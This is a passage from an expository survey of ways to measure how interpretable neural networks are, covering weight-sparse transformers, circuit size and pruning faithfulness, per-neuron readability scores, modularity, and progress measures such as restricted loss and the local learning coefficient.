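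The program sets the number of non-zero weights directly, so it doesn't need a derivative of that number. When Gao and colleagues tried a smooth approximation of the count instead, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

The builder chooses the share of zeros, so that share can't be evidence that the network has become easier to understand. Gao and colleagues instead measured the size of the network's circuits. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it chooses whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it chooses whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, and the correct choice depends on whether the variable was created as a set or a string.

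For each task, they prune the model to the smallest circuit that still does the task well. A node in the circuit is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for each node, balancing task errors against the number of nodes left on. It freezes deleted nodes at their average activation over the pretraining data instead of setting them to zero.

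Pruning stops at a task loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges, e, in the 20 circuits:

score = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20)

For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. One huge circuit therefore can't dominate, and halving a small circuit improves the score as much as halving a large one.

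At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, which severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

The measure takes a lot of compute. The researchers retuned the pruning algorithm's many settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each, so scoring one model on all 20 tasks takes 5,120 runs. A builder could run this on a few checkpoints of a small model, but not continually during training.

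### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive whenever a quote of either type opens a string. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Together they record where the string began and which type of quote must close it.

An attention head in a later layer copies this information to the end of the string. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value the head copies. Here the query is constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quote. The value comes from the second neuron, so the head copies a positive number for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. That number determines which closing quote the model predicts.

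This task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels involved to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

They were less hopeful about a second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In a very long list, the other tokens lower the average, so one would expect the model to close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

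The failed lists are better evidence of understanding than the edge count, because the prediction about them could have been wrong. But interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The researchers examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against its circuit score. The models that no other model beats on both measures form a frontier. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero moves a model along the frontier, so its circuits shrink but it predicts code less well.

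Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shifts the frontier, reducing both the loss and the size of the circuits. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model's simplicity score can get worse as training goes on.

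They could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger models would also take far more memory and computation, because the training method stores and updates every weight, including the zeros. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with 50 million non-zero weights has 50 billion weights in total. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the units that can handle scattered weights. Overall, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal capability.

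Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and see them mainly as research tools. A post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside they accept because it makes the circuits "really clean".

One way to use the method is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the quote type and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

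### Single weights and partly sparse models

Circuit size covers only the chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether people can understand what a single weight does across everything the model reads. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those tokens. One such rule is that the token is `import` or `from`.

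To test a rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is on only where the rule applies

inverse = share that returns when it is on only where the rule does not apply

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If switching it back on only where its rule applies undoes 0.00036 of the increase, and switching it on only everywhere else undoes 0.00004, then recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its rule covers no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new samples of text and requires a reliably high average.

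| Model | Non-zero weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The advantage of the sparse models grows under the stricter test. The exact percentages are less reliable, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved some of them by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of a sparse model's weights are explained if the zeros count as explained. This is true but not very informative, because in a model with 99% zeros it would hold even if nobody understood any of the remaining weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters,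 not what it computes.

Other researchers have made only part of the network sparse, which may require a smaller increase in model size to maintain performance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active in each MLP. Their main model, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, and at most 8 can be active for any token. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the full model's probability for its predicted word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. They estimate that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

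These 12 neurons are not comparable with the 12 nodes of the string-closing circuit, because Korznikov and colleagues counted only MLP neurons. A reader would still have to follow the dense attention between them. The circuits also sometimes left out relevant parts of the model. In their main example, a hungry character goes looking for something to "eat", and 11 neurons gave that word 95% of the probability it had in the full model. With those 11 switched off, the rest of the model still gave it about 20% of that probability.

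*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes attention sparse instead, through further training that aims to preserve performance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses milder weight sparsity. It trained a transformer with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights set to zero. It treats the level of sparsity as one of the choices that can change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

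### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A small circuit explains a model only if the model uses it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained the two story models in the table above, along with other sparse models, and repeated the main experiment. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

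Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. By choosing what to delete, the algorithm can apparently build a mechanism out of parts that the model uses for something else. Consistent with this, some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

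Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by the wrong rule, picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it was not relying on that rule. But pruning often found circuits that used it, and these gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender. Different random starting points led to circuits with opposite behaviour.

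The measured circuit size also depends on details of the pruning. Transformers rescale their activations before each attention layer and MLP. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining nodes, and a few can have the effect of many. When Drori held the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. Setting deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages usually made the circuits smaller, but Drori later regretted this choice because it may have made them less faithful. With deleted nodes set to their averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

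Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training, and warns against judging methods only by how small a circuit they can find at a given loss. Before comparing two models, a builder would have to fix the tasks, the target loss, what counts as a node and how to treat deleted nodes, because a score of 50 edges means little without these details. Gao's tasks are also all short choices between two continuations, so a good score on them is little evidence of how the model handles anything longer.

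Whether a measure counts nodes or edges also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes had averaged 15% of the model's roughly 74,000 nodes, and afterwards they contained slightly more nodes. They contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but only because the whole model had lost weights.

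The same arithmetic could make any sparse model look simpler than it is. If 50 neurons feed another 50, a dense network has 2,500 edges between them and a network with 70% zeros has about 750, but the reader has 100 neurons to understand in both. This probably doesn't explain all of Gao's result, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most comparisons. A more likely reason that Zhang's and Gao's results differ is that Zhang's model had learned its method before any weights were removed, while Gao's had to learn under the sparsity restriction. Zhang also mentions Yan and colleagues, who rewrote a trained model's weights as products of sparse matrices and did find smaller circuits.

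### What people do with a simpler model

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and one of their tests shows why. They checked whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, on and off, without ruining performance on the task. A node that passes is easier to explain because how strongly it responds doesn't matter. With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models (those with fewer non-zero weights) had smaller circuits, but their nodes generally did worse on this test, though the test results were noisy.

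Experiments with people give some support to measuring simplicity by counting parts. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out what simple models would predict and how a prediction would change if the input changed. Participants were less accurate when a model needed more operations. This is about the clearest evidence that a lower count makes a model easier to simulate.

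A person may be able to simulate a model without knowing when to distrust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

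As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the predictions than people who saw no formula.

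The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overvalued the apartment. People who could see the model's formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the reason for the error. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's errors better than those who saw one in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference between the groups.

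The participants were lay people using linear models, so the results may not carry over to researchers studying circuits. But the results do show that a model can become easier to simulate without its mistakes becoming easier to catch. Gao and colleagues found the bracket circuit's weakness with long lists by asking which inputs would break the mechanism, and a reader still has to ask that even when a circuit has few edges.

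## Whether each neuron or group of neurons has one job

A circuit with few parts is still hard to follow if each part does several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore score the parts themselves, which comes closer to what Lipton called decomposability. Most of these scores are for single neurons, but others are for groups of neurons, in the hope that a person could study each group on its own.

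### Overlap with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an automatic score for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter acts as a neuron (they call it a unit) and produces a map of where in the image it responded. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with a collection of images in which people had marked the areas covered by more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, their program:

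1. finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images;
2. marks the areas where the unit exceeds that level;
3. compares those areas with the areas people labelled with each concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is the overlap divided by the combined area:

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Both counts are totals for the whole collection. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 2,000 pixels "lamp", and 300 pixels are in both areas, the combined area is 2,700 pixels and the score is 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This cutoff is low, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A layer's score is the number of different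 concepts it detects, so ten lamp detectors count once.

Researchers checked the program's labels by showing people the image patches that activated each unit most strongly in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted the program's label 71% of the time and the human description 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect. A unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from the collection counts as uninterpretable.

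Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions do. If one neuron responds to lamps and another to dogs, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one neuron that responds to a mixture of the two and another that responds to their difference. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Training had apparently aligned many concepts with single units, even though accuracy didn't require it. The test also shows that a low score doesn't prove the concepts are missing, because they may lie along other directions, where a tool such as a sparse autoencoder could still find them.

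Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Networks with different random starting weights reached similar interpretability scores. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, reduced the score considerably while raising accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network easily rotate its representations as it learns. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer and simplifying the output stage produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further added few new concepts.

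### Ratings by people and by programs

The overlap score can only find concepts on a list made in advance. The alternative is to show people examples of what activates a unit and test whether they can recognize more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) asked participants to choose which of two new images would activate a unit strongly. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The study covered 84 units in each of nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Larger models and larger training sets did not improve the scores, and the study concluded that anyone who wants readable units will have to optimize for them explicitly.

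That requires a score that works without people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each of the two new images, the program finds the most similar image among those known to activate the unit. It then chooses the new image with the closer match. The examples are natural images because earlier experiments found that people learn less from synthetic images made to activate a unit.

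*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) turned this idea into the machine interpretability score. A program compares each new image with examples that activate the unit strongly and examples that activate it weakly. It converts the margin by which the right image scores higher into a number between 0 and 1, then averages over many trials. The companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the score reproduces the human study's ranking of models. The score also predicted how well new participants would do on units the researchers had selected by score. Few automatic measures have been tested this way.

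Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models with higher accuracy tended to have lower average scores. Within a single training run, the average score rose sharply at the start, then slowly fell while accuracy continued to improve. A plausible reason is that early in training many units respond to simple patterns, such as a colour, which are easy to match by eye. A builder who saved the checkpoint with the highest average score would get a poorly trained network.

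Bau and colleagues had found the opposite relationship. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better when reused for a new task, recognising human actions. But Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts across a whole layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units. ResNet was the highest-scoring type of network in Bau and colleagues' study, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet. A wide layer can contain more detectors even if its typical unit is harder to interpret.

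All these programs treat a unit as readable if its strongest activations look alike. They don't measure its weaker activations, and a 2022 experiment on language models showed why this omission matters.

### Designing for readable neurons: the softmax linear unit

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a transformer's MLP neurons more readable by changing the function that each neuron's summed input passes through. They called the replacement the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

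SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the summed inputs to the layer's neurons. The fraction is a neuron's share of the total after exponentiation, which strongly favours the largest input. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first one's share is about 95%, so its output is 3.8 and the others stay at zero. If the same total is spread evenly, as 1, 1, 1 and 1, each neuron's share is 25% and its output is 0.25. A concept that has its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. This penalises superposition without adding a term to the loss.

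To test the result, people looked at the passages of text that activated a neuron most strongly and tried to quickly find a pattern. The share of neurons for which they found a clear pattern rose from 35% to 60%, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary transformer.

It did so only because Elhage and colleagues had added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, after the new function. Without this step, the function made the model worse. But layer normalization can also enlarge outputs that the function had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and empirical evidence that the network used this to keep some concepts spread over many neurons. They concluded that SoLU makes some concepts readable but may make others, which were already hard to read, even harder to find. They still considered it a net gain.

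The rise from 35% to 60% does not show whether they were right, because the people judging the neurons saw only the strongest activations, and the hidden concepts would be in the weak ones. The score would be the same whether the rest of the computation had become clearer, become less clear or stayed as it was. Any score that counts readable neurons has this problem, including the overlap score and the machine interpretability score.

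A builder could also set the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model gets. If it gets much worse, the readable part leaves out something important. When Tigges and colleagues ran this kind of test on an ordinary language model, the loss rose only slightly, which suggests that most of what matters in that model is in the strong activations. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a SoLU model.

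### The 2026 dispute over mixed neurons

SoLU was a response to the belief that ordinary neurons are too mixed to interpret. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model from the same project, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

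Cammarata now credits roughly 90% of neuron poles with one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The change is due partly to better models, and also to better tools and a different view of what counts as one job. For example, one neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who includes the weak activations may count three jobs, while Cammarata counts one with offshoots. The tool also reported jobs for this neuron that seemed unrelated, because it looked only at the preceding words. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

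If these estimates are right, most modern language models would score close to the maximum, so the score would do little to help a builder choose between them. It could still reveal a badly designed layer. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This is hard to reconcile with Bau's experiment, in which batch normalization harmed interpretability, though the two studies used different networks and judged neurons differently. Cammarata advises against optimizing a single "cleanliness" score directly.

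Shone and Dunlap also think neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed, but for a different reason. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its effect stays the same even when different inputs trigger it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and religion if judged by its inputs, but its output makes its job obvious. An automated description of its inputs did not include that job.

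If Shone and Dunlap are right, scores based on what activates a neuron will underrate many neurons, so builders should measure outputs as well. But even a perfect output score wouldn't show which neurons a model uses for a given fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons at once to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could make sense of each one but would have to find them all first.

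Scores of either kind are more convincing if the descriptions allow correct predictions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another model. That model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

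*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in safety work. Neurons selected by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, which is closer to what a builder needs than a high percentage of neurons that each have one job.

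Independent evidence supports working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Builders who use neurons also don't have to train a sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint.

inneratom-ai disputes how far the evidence goes. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, took its sparsity figures from a single mixture-of-experts model. In such a model a component called a router chooses the blocks for each token, so a neuron can look selective merely because the router has already sorted the tokens it receives. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from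 the sorting. The same check has yet to be run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of block depends less on what the token is. Nor has inneratom-ai tested the 90% estimate, although a labelling study is planned.

The result also depends on the choice of text. A neuron that has one job on ordinary text might have another on text the audit left out. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers wanted interpretability partly to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

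Even if every MLP neuron had one job, a person would still have to understand how information travels between layers. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model near its full capacity compresses concepts in the residual stream and not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, a neuron score can be accurate and still miss most of the overlap between concepts.

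### Scoring the division into groups

A modular network would let people skip much of this detail. If the neurons formed groups with few connections between them, a person could study each group separately, much as a programmer can read one part of a program without reading the rest.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues measured this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line between two points, with a strength equal to the weight's absolute value. A good division has little total strength on the lines between groups. That alone would reward splitting off a single weakly connected neuron, so they used the normalized cut, which takes the size of each group into account. For two groups A and B:

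normalized cut = cut(A, B) ÷ vol(A) + cut(A, B) ÷ vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the lines between the groups, and vol(A) is the sum of the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in A, which counts lines inside the group twice. With two groups, the result is between 0 and 2, and lower means more modular.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

| Connection | Strength |
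|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 3 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 | 3 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 3 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 | 3 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | 1 |

One group contains everything numbered 1, and the other contains everything numbered 2. The two weak lines cross between the groups, so the cut is 2. The lines inside each group have a total strength of 6, which counts twice. Adding 2 for the crossing lines gives each group a volume of 14. The normalized cut is 2/14 + 2/14, or about 0.29. If the two outputs swap groups, the cut rises to 8 and the normalized cut to about 1.14.

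A real network has far too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that finds a good division without trying them all. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than networks with random starting weights. A few large weights could produce this result, so they also compared each trained network with random networks that had the same distribution of weights, and the trained networks were often still more modular. They also found ways to encourage modularity during training, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks.

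The score depends only on the weights, so a builder can calculate it at every checkpoint. But it can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose the hidden neurons in the example turn negative values into zero. If a builder multiplies all the weights into hidden neuron 1 by 10 and divides the weight out of it by 10, the outputs stay exactly the same. But the score for the original division rises from 0.29 to 0.63, and a different division now scores better. Builders therefore have to put the weights on a common scale before comparing networks.

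### Penalising long connections

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, encourages groups to form by giving each neuron a position in space. Brains have mostly short connections, and the method imitates this by charging more for long ones:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × the sum over all connections of |weight| × (base charge + distance)

The setting λ determines the strength of the penalty on connections. A weight of 0.5 between neurons 4 units apart adds 2 to the distance part of the sum, while the same weight over 1 unit adds 0.5. Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but cannot move a neuron, so about every 200 steps the program swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer if that would shorten their connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it affects which weights later training will shrink.

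Liu and colleagues showed that related neurons ended up close together in small networks. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) asked whether this closeness makes circuits easier to find. Nainani trained five versions of a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then searched each for a circuit that detects closed loops and another that detects straight lines.

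For loops, the search used pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. It ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value for an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effect in each layer formed the circuit. In this table, the output gap is the average difference between the output scores of the circuit and those of the full network:

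| Training method | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 seconds |
| Penalty on weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 seconds |
| Penalty on weights and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 seconds |
| Full method, with swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 seconds |

Nainani's figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that modular training significantly improves both the quality of the circuits and the speed of finding them. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary penalty on weights, which does not depend on position. For straight lines, the full method's advantage over that penalty was well within the margin of error. The search for loops was less than 2% faster than in the unpenalised network. Penalised networks may also generally have smaller output scores, which would make the gap smaller even if the circuit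 were no better.

Nainani estimated the margins of error by repeatedly sampling test images but trained only one network per method, so luck in the starting weights could explain some of the differences. The modular network's circuits were the sparsest, but the network itself was sparse to begin with. Swapping also increased the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower. Nainani didn't ask people whether they could follow the circuits, and the test covered only one small network on one easy dataset.

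### Does a neat graph mean a neat division of work?

A network can have a nearly perfect normalized cut without dividing its work at all. For example, two separate halves could each learn to recognise every digit, and the final output could average their answers. Almost no connections would run between the halves, but someone who wants to know how the network recognises an 8 would have to study both.

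Even in a clearly separated group, a single neuron can do several unrelated jobs. Nainani warns that penalties on connections might cause this by leaving so few connections that the remaining neurons have to take on more jobs. The network would then look tidier on a diagram, but each neuron would be harder to describe, so a builder who uses a modularity score also needs a score for individual neurons.

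To find out whether groups have separate jobs, a researcher can switch off one group at a time and test the network on each task. If switching off group A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on digits with loops and by 2 on digits without them, and switching off group B does the reverse, that is good evidence that the groups are divided by function. If switching off either group lowers accuracy by about 20 points on both kinds of digit, the groups are divided only in their wiring. The test needs just one run over the test set for each group, so it is practical to repeat at many checkpoints. However, someone has to choose the tasks, and a group will appear to have no job if its job is not among them.

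## Tracking how internal structure forms from checkpoint to checkpoint

A builder can track neuron scores through training, but these measure how readable the neurons are, not what the network is learning to do with them. The loss may not show this either. In grokking, for example, a network memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. Researchers have looked for measures that show what happens inside the network during that delay.

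### A network that learns to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

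They then worked out how the finished network did it. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. It does this at five speeds at once, called the key frequencies. At frequency k, counting up by 1 means moving k/113 of the way round. The score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

score(c) ≈ the sum, over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, of αₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

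Every wave peaks at the correct answer, but with a single wave some wrong answers would score almost as high. The wave at frequency 14 gives 0.998 for an answer that is 8 too high, compared with 1 for the correct one. The wave at frequency 35 gives −0.99 for the same wrong answer, so adding the waves separates it from the correct one.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five cut the loss by 70%.

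### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a number that changes smoothly before a sudden jump in performance and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from their explanation. At each checkpoint, they ran the network on all the pairs and used a Fourier transform to split its output scores into waves.

- For **restricted loss**, they kept only the waves that the formula uses, plus a constant, and calculated the loss from those. It falls as the general method improves.
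- For **excluded loss**, they deleted only the key frequencies and calculated the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so losing five does them little harm. A rise therefore means that the network has come to depend on the general method even for pairs it had memorized.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
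| 0–1,400: memorization | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary losses showed almost no sign of the general solution during the 8,000 epochs in which it formed. Test performance jumped only when the network lost its memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero during training, because the general solution needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalized.

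Both measures require the list of key frequencies, which came from the finished network, so nobody watching the run at epoch 5,000 could have calculated either loss. Even with the list, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. They also warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and applies only to small networks on this one task.

A builder can use measures developed on well-understood networks to study one that nobody understands yet. Some mechanisms appear in many language models, and researchers already have scores for them. But no score exists for a new mechanism, which is the kind a builder would most want to know about.

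### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights, and it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Around the current weights is a region of settings that raise the loss by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

If a network has d weights and the loss rises quadratically as any of them changes, λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. If only the sum of two weights matters, one can rise while the other falls without changing the loss, so together they add 1/2 instead of 1. λ is therefore roughly half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. Directions in which the loss rises very slowly at first count for less.

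Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers sample it. A program starts at the current weights and takes small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while an added penalty keeps it close to the start. It records the loss as it goes:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the current weights)

Here n is the number of data samples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If nβ is 30 and the average loss is 2 higher than at the start, the estimate is 60. In a network where few directions affect the loss, most random moves barely change it, so the average rises little and the estimate is low.

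The sampling settings must be chosen carefully. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the solution being measured and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, while too small a value may let the sampling move to a different solution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) found stable estimates across ten training runs of a transformer with about 3.4 million weights, and in each run λ was a tiny fraction of the number of weights.

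### Stages in small transformers

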